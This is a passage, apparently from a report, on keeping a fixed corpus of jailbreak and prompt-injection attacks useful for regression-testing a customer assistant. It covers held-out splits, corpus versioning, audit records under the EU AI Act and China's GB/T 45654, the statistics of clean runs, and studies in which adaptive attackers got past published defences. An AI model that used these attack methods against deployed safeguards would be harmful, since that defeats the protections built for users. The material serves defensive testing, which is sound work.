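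*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even more extreme result. A small detector, protectai-v2, had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Its F1 was zero on 200 JailbreakBench prompts that the study treats as unseen. The study attributes the drop to memorisation, which is plausible given the overlap. But the JailbreakBench behaviours are plain requests, half of them harmful, with no jailbreak around them. A detector built to recognise the wording of prompt injections might flag none of them even if it had memorised nothing.

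Young counts JailbreakBench among the familiar public sets, while *GuardNet* uses it as the unfamiliar one. Both can be right, because whether a prompt is contaminated depends on the model. A company that buys a new guardrail therefore can't assume that prompts unfamiliar to the old guardrail are also unfamiliar to the new one.

### Why a saturated corpus can still detect a relapse

Saturation is a serious defect in a test meant to rank models or find new weaknesses, but it is close to the intended result in a regression test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* draws this distinction for tests of AI agents in general. Tests of what an agent can do should start with a low pass rate, to leave room for progress, while regression tests should pass nearly 100% of the time, so that a drop means something has broken. Once an agent passes almost all of the capability tests, they can "graduate"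 into the regression suite.

The extremism scores in the GPT-5.5 card show why a category can be worth keeping after models reach a perfect score. Three models in a row scored 1.000, so the category couldn't show which of them was best. GPT-5.5 then scored 0.925 on the same prompts. Deleting the category after the third perfect score would have hidden this possible regression. The drop may have been chance, since OpenAI says that most of the declines in the table were not statistically significant and doesn't single this one out.

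The argument holds only for cases that could still fail, and some stored attacks may no longer work even without safeguards. Once a year, the company could run the corpus against a copy of the assistant with no guardrail or safety instructions. Suppose 300 of the 500 attacks work on that copy and five work on the real assistant. At least 295 passes then depend on defences that a later change could remove. The company should keep those cases however long they have been passing, and look among the other 200 for cases to replace.

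Patching also limits what replaying a fixed corpus can detect. If a filter matches a stored prompt word for word, replaying that prompt can show that the filter was removed, but not that the model behind it has become weaker.

### Dividing the corpus into parts

A corpus needs stable prompts to measure a trend and new prompts to stay relevant. Zhang and colleagues favour tests that generate fresh attacks for each model, but they recognise that this makes scores harder to compare. The company can get both kinds of information by dividing its 500 attacks:

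| Part | Attacks | Who can read them | When they change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen core | 250 | The whole team | At most once a year, with a new version number |
| Rotating part | 150 | The whole team | Every quarter |
| Held-out part | 100 | Two testers who don't work on the defences | Whenever the engineers have seen a case |

The core includes every critical case and is used to track the long-term trend. The rotating part contains recent attack methods and reworded versions of older cases. The 250 harmless requests stay with the core, and each new attack is added along with a harmless counterpart.

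#### Admitting new failures

OpenAI says it reproduces jailbreaks reported for GPT-5.6, adds a defence and then retests the jailbreaks. For Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks. Anthropic recommends turning user-reported failures into test cases and suggests that 20 to 50 simple tasks are enough to start with. That number is for teams early in development, when changes have large effects, and would be too small to detect a modest rise in attack success rate (ASR).

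Before adding a failure to the corpus, the customer-assistant company should reproduce it and check that the judge was right. A tester then writes ten reworded versions with the same goal and method, confirms that each works on the unrepaired assistant, and randomly assigns five to the rotating part and five to the held-out part. The engineers see only the five in the rotating part when they write the repair.

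This random split avoids the main problem in Young's comparison, where the familiar and unfamiliar prompts also differed in style and difficulty. Suppose ten failures in one year yield 100 reworded attacks, 50 visible and 50 hidden. After the repairs, one visible attack and nine hidden ones still work. If visibility made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 2% of the time. Versions of the same attack tend to succeed or fail together, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests. It would still be a good reason to think the engineers had repaired particular wordings and left part of the weakness in place.

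Held-out cases lose their value with use. When one succeeds, the engineers have to see it to fix the weakness it exposed, so it moves to the rotating part and a tester writes a replacement. Each replay also sends every held-out prompt to the supplier of the company's model, so the company should check whether its contract lets the supplier train on that data.

#### Duplicates and outdated labels

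Reworded versions of the same prompt can make a corpus look broader than it is. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage in a way meant to ignore such duplicates. It records a model's internal activity while the model reads a small set of harmful prompts, extracts the main patterns in that activity, and measures how widely a test suite activates them. In the paper's experiments, the measure gave higher scores to good jailbreak suites and was insensitive to redundant or harmless prompts.

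This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have. The company can apply the same principle more crudely by grouping the versions of each attack into a family and reporting how many families contain at least one successful attack. It can then drop some versions from large families to make room for new attacks.

Labels can also become outdated. In the GPT-5.5 card, the score for hate fell from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow, so the test was at fault rather than the model. Similarly, when a company changes its refund rules, an answer that broke the old rules may be correct under the new ones. The company should then relabel the case, rescore the saved answers from earlier versions and record the reason.

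Keeping a corpus useful takes regular work, and someone has to be responsible for it. Anthropic found that it worked best for a dedicated team to own the testing infrastructure while product teams and specialists contributed most of the cases. A smaller company might name one owner and have customer-service staff send in unusual conversations they come across.

### Changing the corpus without breaking the trend

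Suppose the company replaces part of its corpus in June and names the result version 4. An ASR of 1% on version 3 in March is then not comparable with one of 6% on version 4 in June. The remedy is to run both versions of the corpus on the same assistant at least once:

| | Corpus version 3 | Corpus version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| March assistant | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | Not run |
| June assistant | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 30 of 500 (6.0%) |
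| September assistant | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 22 of 500 (4.4%) |

Comparing the results within each column shows that the assistant changed little between March and June, and that the June figure of 6% reflects the harder corpus. From June to September, the ASR fell by 1.6 points on version 4, while version 3 was too saturated to show any change. The company should plot the two series as separate lines that overlap in June. Joining them by multiplying the March result by 30/4 would give 7.5%, but the denominator is a count of only four successes, and one more would lower the answer to 6%.

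Running the March assistant on version 4 is even better, if the supplier still offers the old model. OpenAI did something similar when it changed how HealthBench, its test of medical answers, worked for the GPT-5.5 card and recomputed the scores of four earlier models. If version 4 contains attacks that testers developed against the June assistant, the company should report the results on those attacks separately, since they favour the September assistant.

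Even small additions can distort the overall attack success rate (ASR). If the company adds 50 repaired failures and the assistant passes all of them, five successful attacks out of 500 become five out of 550, and the ASR falls from 1.0% to 0.9% even though the assistant hasn't changed. Reporting the frozen core separately avoids this.

### A year's schedule

Replaying a fixed corpus takes a lot of computer time but little staff time, while searching for new attacks depends heavily on skilled people. In a hypothetical plan, a company has 100 working days a year for both and expects to change its assistant 24 times in that year.

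| Work | Calculation | Staff days |
|---|---|---|
| Replay after every change | 24 × half a day | 12 |
| Monthly replay of the live assistant | 12 × half a day | 6 |
| Upkeep of the corpus | 4 × 4 days | 16 |
| Planned searches for new attacks | 4 × 10 days | 40 |
| Reserve for extra searches | | 26 |

Replays after changes produce 36,000 answers a year (24 changes × 2 versions × 750 prompts), and monthly replays add 9,000. People read only the new failures and a sample of the rest, so replay takes 18 days and searching takes up to 66. This split is a judgement, and a company that changes its assistant every day would need a different one. But replay shouldn't take up all the available days just because it is easy to schedule and always produces a number.

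In the first quarter, the company freezes the new core, runs the old and new versions of the corpus side by side, and has its testers try to obtain refunds and personal data through conversation. The second quarter's search covers instructions hidden in documents and emails, and the third quarter's covers the languages other than English that customers use. In the fourth quarter, the company hires outside testers who haven't seen the corpus, because its own staff may by now be repeating themselves. It also runs the corpus on the weakened copy of the assistant and chooses which cases to replace. Throughout the year, the company adds each confirmed failure to the corpus as soon as testers find it.

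A routine edit to the system prompt needs only a replay, provided the results show nothing unusual. Some events justify an extra search:

- The company replaces the model or turns on a reasoning mode.
- The assistant gains a tool, a source of documents, a language or a new group of users.
- Researchers publish a new method of attack, as opposed to a new wording of an old one.
- A customer or tester confirms a failure in a category that had none.
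- Hidden versions of repaired attacks succeed much more often than visible ones.

The size of the search should depend on how much has changed. In this plan, a model swap in August takes ten days from the reserve, a new refund tool takes eight because a successful attack on it would cost money, and a newly published method takes three. That leaves five days for an incident late in the year. OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 were far larger. They used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, and OpenAI planned to continue them throughout deployment.

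A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the assistant may be secure or the testers may have run out of ideas. If two planned searches in a row produce no new cases, the company should change the testers or their methods before it considers cutting the budget.

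## Replay results as evidence for audits and regulators

A large customer, an auditor, a regulator or, after an incident, a court may also want to see a company's replay results. How useful the results are to them depends on what the relevant rule requires. Some rules require a record that testing took place, others a minimum score on a set of questions, and others an effort to find new risks. A replay produces a record and a score, but it doesn't look for new risks.

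*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compares Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance, and GB/T 45654, a Chinese national standard. All three call for documented evidence of what an organisation measured, how it did so and how uncertain the result is, but none requires a particular academic benchmark.

### Records of testing

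The customer-assistant company may need a record of its tests even if no AI law applies to it. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* reports that lawyers and testers at the security conference RSAC 2026 argued that red-teaming has become compulsory in practice, although the law doesn't always require it. The attorney David Patariu expects regulators and company boards to ask what a company tested, what it found and what it did afterwards. Scattered tickets in a task tracker wouldn't be enough. These are practitioners' predictions, not court rulings, but keeping such a record takes little extra work. A replay log already covers the tests and the findings, so staff only have to add what they did about each failure.

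The panel also warned that opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain test records. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of court, but copying a lawyer on an email isn't enough to secure it. Patariu advises involving lawyers before testing begins, because claiming privilege afterwards looks like an attempt to hide documents. The security consultant Kip Boyle is most concerned about problems that a company finds but decides not to fix, because the records could become damaging evidence against it.

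The company's list of accepted failures is a document of this kind. Adding why each failure is tolerable is better than destroying the list, because without it the raw log would still show the failures and nobody would be tracking them. The company should also decide in advance which results it wants to share, because a report shown to customers and auditors is usually hard to keep privileged.

A good record covers more than scores. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits, which mainly examine a system's results after deployment, from assurance, which also examines how the organisation built and tested it. An attack success rate (ASR) is evidence about results. For assurance, the company would also have to show who chooses the prompts, who can change them and what happens when one succeeds. Kim and colleagues describe NIST's framework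 and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as mainly for organisations' internal use. They favour outside assessors because people who assess their own product have a conflict of interest.

### A question bank with pass marks

China's GB/T 45654-2025 comes closest to requiring a fixed corpus. This standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to providers that offer such services to the public, and mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but providers have a practical reason to meet it because it supports the official filing and registration of these services.

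Under the main text, at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which include inciting separatism, gender discrimination and violating privacy. An appendix "for reference" explains how to test this and adds pass marks for refusals:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human scoring and 1,000 for automated scoring | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks, under both kinds of scoring |
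| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The largest bank must have at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, so the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. The questions the model should answer cover sensitive but permissible subjects, such as Chinese history, ethnicity and gender. A model that refused everything would pass the second test in the table but fail the third.

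The appendix doesn't require any of the questions to be jailbreaks, which is a serious gap if the score is used as evidence of jailbreak resistance. The models that Park and colleagues tested refused every plain harmful request, but many of the same requests succeeded when posed as jailbreaks. The standard does separately require providers to monitor inputs for injection and other adversarial attacks.

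The standard also requires a process for repeating the in-house assessment after important model updates, and its assessment method includes checking that records exist for each one. It doesn't define "important", so a provider could argue that an edited system prompt doesn't count.

The banks aren't strictly fixed corpora, because providers have to update them at least once a month and each test uses a random sample. The appendix sets no minimum number of new questions for these updates. To detect a regression, a provider should therefore save the sample and send it to both versions of the model. The pass mark alone wouldn't reveal one, since a model's score could drop from 99% to 91% and the model would pass both times.

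Random sampling also lets a model that should fail pass if the test is repeated enough times. Suppose a model wrongly answers 30 of the 500 questions it should refuse, or 6%, when the limit is 5%. On a random sample of 300, it has about a 17% chance of wrongly answering 15 or fewer and passing. With five separate samples, its chance of passing at least once is about 60%. An auditor therefore needs to see every run, including those that failed.

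CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, is unsure how enforceable the stricter measures are, given intense competition and rapid model updates in China.

### Testing that has to look for new risks

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, but sets no pass mark. The evaluation must include conducting and documenting adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks".

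The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of such models, was drafted on the assumption that the Act's duties for these models would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. A company that only builds a customer assistant on another firm's model isn't a provider of such a model, though its supplier may be.

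A replay meets part of Article 55. It is standardised and easy to document, and comparing results before and after adding a filter provides evidence about mitigation. A provider could argue that a replay also identifies risks, because a stored attack that gets a new model to help with a biological weapon reveals a systemic risk in that model. This argument has some force because the Code already specifies four risks that signatories have to consider, so they don't have to discover these categories themselves: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

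A replay can reveal a risk only if one of the stored attacks succeeds. A corpus that nobody has updated for two years would hardly reflect the state of the art. Article 55 doesn't expressly rule out relying on replay alone, but doing so would be hard to reconcile with the duty to identify risks.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits its signatories to evaluations that include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's capabilities and emergent properties. A signatory that only replayed a fixed corpus would not meet this commitment, because a fixed corpus isn't open-ended.

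Providers can decline to sign the Code, but the EU AI Act requires those that follow neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to demonstrate other adequate means of compliance to the Commission. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

Replaying the corpus after every change would suit the Code's "lighter-touch" evaluations well. Signatories commit to running these evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points that they define and justify themselves, such as a date, a stage of development or a change in who can use the model. The evaluations don't have to meet the stricter standards for full ones, and a worrying result can lead to a broader assessment. The Code also requires evidence that safeguards are sufficiently robust to jailbreaking, and replay could provide some of it.

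Evidence under the Code can also become outdated. Signatories must update their report on a model if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of its evaluations, meaning how well the results predict behaviour outside the test. A new jailbreak method that the corpus doesn't cover could be such a development. If the provider deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

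A signatory has fewer duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. It doesn't have to give outside evaluators the same access or publish a summary of its report. To qualify, the new model's capability scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. There must also be no known differences in safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. Replaying old attacks is a good way to look for such differences. A provider that never does this will know of fewer of them, so a regulator should ask how thoroughly the provider searched.

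### What an auditor needs from a replay record

An auditor usually wasn't there when the company ran the test, so the record has to show which configuration the company tested, including the settings that make a baseline comparable. It also has to show that the company chose the prompts and pass marks before it saw the results. The auditor needs the raw answers too, because a table of scores can't show whether the judge scored them correctly.

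The European Commission's Code provides a useful minimum for reporting and record-keeping, even for companies it doesn't cover. Signatories report all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how they ran and scored the tests. They also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. They keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

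Five samples are enough to understand what a test involves but too few to check the judge. If the judge mislabels 5% of answers, a random sample of five has only a 23% chance of including a mislabelled one. The auditor would need about 60 for a 95% chance. The company should keep all the answers and restrict access to them, because some will contain harmful or personal information.

The record also has to be useful if someone finds a fault in the test months later. A 2026 commentary in SC Media gives examples. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems through outside evaluators' test environments. OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in an evaluation with the testing company Irregular, whose supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to a single issue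 in one evaluation scenario.

The commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt" that records the date, the version of the harness (the software that runs the test), the network access in force, the permitted targets, the configuration of the model and safeguards, whether the customer shared the environment with others, and where to find the saved evidence. It also proposes two contract terms. The evaluator would have to notify customers of a serious fault in any environment their tests used, even if it found the fault during someone else's test, and customers could ask which of their past runs the fault affected.

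These proposals come from tests in which models could act on other computers, so a replay that only collects text is less dangerous. But the same kind of record would also help with ordinary mistakes. Suppose an outside firm runs the company's replays and discovers in November that one version of its harness counted unanswered prompts as refusals. If each record includes the harness version, the firm can quickly identify the affected runs instead of having to doubt every result from that year.

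### A common test for small firms

A small firm may not be able to afford its own red team or design its own corpus. Kim and colleagues argue that many organisations lack the resources to create their own assurance process, and that a standard one would make results easier to compare. They tried their framework on two AI systems and interviewed six experts, so the evidence for it is preliminary. Their argument supports a shared jailbreak corpus, though they don't propose one. If an outside body maintained the prompts, judge and report format, a small firm would only have to run the test and review the failures, and its customers could compare suppliers.

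Without shared materials, even a simple test can take a lot of work. Under the Chinese appendix, a provider needs at least 3,000 questions across the three banks and has to update them monthly. People have to score at least 1,600 sampled answers. At one minute per answer, scoring would take about 27 hours, not counting the time needed to write the questions.

The main argument against a common test is that a pass mark gives firms a reason to tune their systems to the questions. The Chinese standard suggests, among other measures, using a bank of risky questions to optimise the model and then retest it. The appendix doesn't require providers to keep the final test questions separate.

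Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 300 of 2,000 questions, so 85% of its answers are acceptable. Engineers train it on those questions and fix 200 of the unsafe answers, which raises the score to 95%. If the training taught the model only those 200 answers, it would still fail about 15% of new questions of the same kind, and the firm would pass the audit without having made the model much safer.

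Pass marks can also distort priorities. If the pass mark is 90%, a firm whose model scores 89% has a strong reason to fix whatever is easiest, while a firm whose model scores 91% has little reason to fix anything. The score also doesn't measure severity, so a model can pass even if 100 of its 1,000 answers contain a listed risk, however serious.

The EU Code offers more protection against tuning. In its glossary, the European Commission lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that an evaluation is sound. Signatories also agree not to train on the tests independent outside evaluators run after release, unless the evaluators expressly permit it. But the Code has no common pass mark. Each signatory sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, which makes results harder to compare.

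A shared test is still worth having as a minimum for firms that would otherwise test very little. The body that runs it should keep some prompts secret, replace them regularly and report severe failures separately. It should also publish actual scores, so that a firm just above the pass mark still has a reason to improve.

### Faults in the test itself

A complete record can still contain wrong results if the testing software is faulty. Li and colleagues studied this problem in audits that check whether a benchmark measures what it should. Such an audit makes small changes to the questions and checks whether scores change only when they should. They audited five safety benchmarks with two small open-weight models, using 200 questions per benchmark, and documented the faults in their own software.

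They group these faults into five types. The last column of this table applies each type to a jailbreak replay, which they didn't test.

| Fault | Example from the study | Possible equivalent in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| A change has no effect on the test | On two benchmarks, new labels for the answer options never reached the scoring software | The harness keeps sending the old system prompt, so the "new" version shows no regressions |
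| Software can't read the answers | It could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong | The judge counts unreadable answers as refusals |
| The score doesn't measure what it should | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant an extreme preference for stereotypes | The harness counts refusals of harmless requests as passes |
| The uncertainty calculation ignores pairing | It sampled the original and changed questions separately | The company compares two totals instead of the same prompts on both versions |
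| The result has two opposite readings | A score that didn't change could mean a fair model or a broken benchmark | An ASR of zero could mean strong safeguards or attacks that never worked |

Li and colleagues introduced one fault while repairing another. Their new scoring software compared the probabilities of two possible answers to decide whether a model classified a text as toxic. But it checked only the 50 most likely tokens, which for most questions included neither answer. In those cases the software defaulted to the more common label, so two kinds of changes to the questions appeared to have no effect. The researchers noticed only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

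Li and colleagues then applied a six-part check to the ten combinations of model and benchmark. None qualified as confirmed evidence, but none could have, because two of the six checks were still only proposals. The result therefore doesn't reflect the quality of the benchmarks. The study is a single case with two models, and Li and colleagues don't claim their list of faults is complete. It is good evidence that plausible scores can hide serious errors, but it doesn't show how common such errors are.

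Their most useful recommendation is to publish a history of faults and repairs with the results. Each entry has eight fields:

- an identifier and the type of fault
- when and how someone found it
- which results it affected
- what the wrong result looked like to a reader
- whether the fault was there from the start or came from a repair
- the fix, with a test that fails on the old code
- the result before and after the fix
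- whether any part of the fault remains, and why

The customer-assistant company could also add two checks to each replay. Before scoring the new answers, the judge scores 20 saved answers that people have already labelled, ten as safe and ten as unsafe. The harness also tests the connection by sending one harmless prompt whose correct answer depends on a code word in the new system prompt. If the assistant answers incorrectly, the harness is probably testing the wrong version.

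### A sample evidence entry

The following entry is invented. It covers the company's September replay of version 4 of its corpus.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 22 of 500 stored attacks succeeded (4.4%), compared with 30 (6.0%) against the June assistant |
| Scope | English text only; jailbreaks and prompt injections; corpus hash on file |
| System tested | Complete assistant on test accounts; full configuration on file |
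| Harness and judge | Harness 2.4, judge 6; all 20 control answers scored correctly; code-word check passed |
| Changes since June | 6 attacks succeeded only in September and 14 only in June; two-sided *p* = 0.12 |
| Effect of visibility | 13 of the 400 attacks that engineers could read succeeded (3.3%), and 9 of the 100 hidden ones (9.0%) |
| Critical attacks | 80 prompts, 29 attempts each, no successes |
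| Harmless requests | 10 of 250 refused (4.0%) |
| Exceptions | Three attacks timed out; a tester resent them and none succeeded. The head of customer service has accepted two serious failures until 30 November, with reasons on file |
| Other runs | One earlier run of this version, which the tester stopped after a network failure; log on file |
| Correction | Harness 2.3 counted timeouts as refusals from its first release. On 12 September a tester noticed that the June run had seven fewer answers than prompts. Resending those prompts raised the June count from 28 to 30. Version 2.4 fixes the fault, and a new test fails on the old code |
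| Raw answers | In restricted storage; an auditor can choose the sample |
| Testers | Two employees who don't work on the defences; no outside check |
| Limits | No evidence about other languages, attacks outside the corpus or attackers who adapt to the answers. The improvement since June could be chance. The higher rate on hidden attacks suggests that 4.4% is too low for attacks the engineers haven't seen. An attack that works once in 100 tries would escape 29 attempts about 75% of the time |
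| Valid until | The next change to the model, system prompt, guardrail, tools or documents, or the next monthly replay, whichever comes first |

An auditor could check much of this entry in a day. The corpus hash shows whether the prompts match the ones on file, and the complete list of runs shows whether the company kept only the best result. The auditor could also choose 60 answers at random, score them without seeing the judge's labels, and replay the six newly successful attacks on both versions.

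## What passing a known corpus shows about security

An auditor could confirm every line of the evidence entry and still not know how hard the customer assistant is to jailbreak. Suppose that in the company's next replay, unlike September's, none of the 500 stored attacks works. Before concluding that the assistant is secure, the company has to ask how often an insecure assistant would get the same result.

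In a July preprint, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses basic probability to explain what passing a known corpus shows about security. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, so she has a professional interest in how people judge security tests. But the formulas she uses are easy to check and much older than AI red-teaming.

### The arithmetic of a clean run

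If each of *n* independent attacks has the same probability *p* of working, the probability that all of them fail is:

P(clean run) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The company doesn't know *p*, but it can find the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening, and use that as an upper bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Kaur credits it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

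AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model answers none of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The true rate could be much lower, but it could also be high enough to matter. If each request has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the model still has a 59.4% chance of answering none of the 520. At that rate, it would answer about 100 of every 100,000 such requests.

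This table gives the chance of a clean run for other test sizes:

| True success rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A clean run on 520 prompts is good evidence against an attack success rate of 1% but almost no evidence against one of 0.01%. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 prompts to bring the chance of a clean run below 5%.

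The company shouldn't quote the 0.6% upper bound that the rule of three gives for its 500 attacks, because its engineers have read 400 of them and repaired the assistant until those 400 stopped working. A clean run on those 400 mostly shows that the repairs are still in place. Only the 100 held-out attacks provide much evidence about attacks the engineers haven't seen, and a clean run on them gives an upper bound of about 3%.

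### Similar prompts count for less

The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent, but versions of the same attack tend to succeed or fail together. Survey researchers correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree. The value of ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

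Suppose a corpus of 500 attacks that the engineers haven't seen consists of 50 families of ten. The upper bound after a clean run then depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 263 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 6% |

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the rule of three is only a rough method. For a published figure, she recommends a statistical model that directly includes the similarity between prompts. The rough method is good enough to show that 500 prompts can have an effective sample size below 100.

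Repeated attempts raise the same problem. In September the company sent each of its 80 critical prompts 29 times, and no attempt succeeded. Treating these as 2,320 independent attempts gives an upper bound of 0.13% on the success rate. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size falls to about 155 and the bound rises to 1.9%. The repeats provide little evidence about critical attacks that the company didn't store.

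Published safety reports can also leave this unclear. Kaur points to Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts, each sampled five times, had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The share of such prompts is probably between 0.33% and 3.09%, but users receive individual answers, and the card doesn't give the number of bad answers out of 1,640. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with enough information to correct for similarity between prompts.

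### When the attacker chooses the prompts

Even a carefully corrected bound applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the corpus. Suppose the company's attacks are all in English and the assistant gives away addresses whenever someone asks in Portuguese. The upper bound for English attacks may be correct, but an attacker who tries Portuguese will succeed every time. Kaur argues formally that a clean run puts no limit on the real failure rate if the failures all lie in an area that the test hardly samples and attackers nearly always use.

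She also compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But most real users aren't attackers, so a benchmark could differ from ordinary conversation and still closely resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a better comparison.

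Experiments with adaptive attackers are more informative. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran such experiments in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The paper objects that developers usually test defences on a static set of attack strings, or with weak search methods not designed for the defence. The group instead tuned and scaled up four general search methods: gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human-guided exploration. They got past 12 recent defences, most of them with an ASR above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

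These attackers were experts, and a dishonest customer who wants a refund is unlikely to put in the same effort, so the 90% figure is a poor forecast for a shop's AI assistant. But the study shows that a defence can score almost perfectly in its developers' own tests and still fail almost completely against an attacker who studies it.

#### Fifteen rounds instead of one

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper listed at the machine learning conference ICML, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from seeing how an AI assistant responds. They wrote 21 scenarios in which the assistant has a task and a rule, such as drafting support replies without including a certain code. Another AI model plays the attacker for up to 15 rounds, and after each round it sees the assistant's reply and whether the attack worked. The assistant has no memory of earlier rounds.

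Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each pair of models played five contests per scenario, for a total of 945, or 315 per defender. The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won by each stage.

| Defender | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
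| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 7.3% | 16.8% |

The success rates were still rising when the contests ended. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues on the conference website gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, which leads to the same conclusion.

Part of the increase could come from having 15 tries instead of one. To check, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with two kinds of attacker, both limited to 15 attempts. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, and the one that couldn't won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the assistant had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 wins against none is still a large difference. This suggests that sending stored prompts more often is a poor substitute for letting an attacker learn from its earlier attempts.

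But the first-round figures probably understate what a good corpus would find. The attacker had no evidence that those newly written prompts worked, whereas a company can fill its corpus with attacks that have succeeded before. Jain and colleagues also tested this by saving the prompt sequences from 62 successful contests and replaying each one three times, unchanged, against all three models. The saved attacks worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 11.8% of trials against the other two.

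About a third of the replays failed against the model the attacks were found on, although nobody had repaired anything, so a single pass on a known attack doesn't show that a repair has worked. The low success rate on other models shows that a corpus built against an old model can strongly favour a new one. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked in 25 of 36 replays against GPT-5.4 but in only 1 of 36 against Opus 4.6. A company that switched from GPT-5.4 to Opus 4.6 would see its ASR on those attacks fall from 69% to 3%, even though the two models did about equally well when the attacker could adapt.

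The study has several limits. Most combinations of scenario and models had only five contests, the assistants had no working tools, and the attacking models may have refused to try methods that a person would use. A broader scoring rule, which also counts protected text that appears inside a refusal, raises the total from 108 successful attacks to 152.

The assistants' lack of memory may also have made them easier to beat than some real products. In a separate test on three scenarios, giving the assistant a record of the earlier rounds reduced the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. A company that can recognise a returning attacker therefore has a defence that replaying isolated prompts doesn't measure.

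### What failing a public test shows

A fixed test is much more conclusive when a system fails it than when it passes. The best example is FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which uses 67 static techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request. The rest are 21 additions such as personas, 17 transformations such as encodings, and six follow-up messages written in advance.

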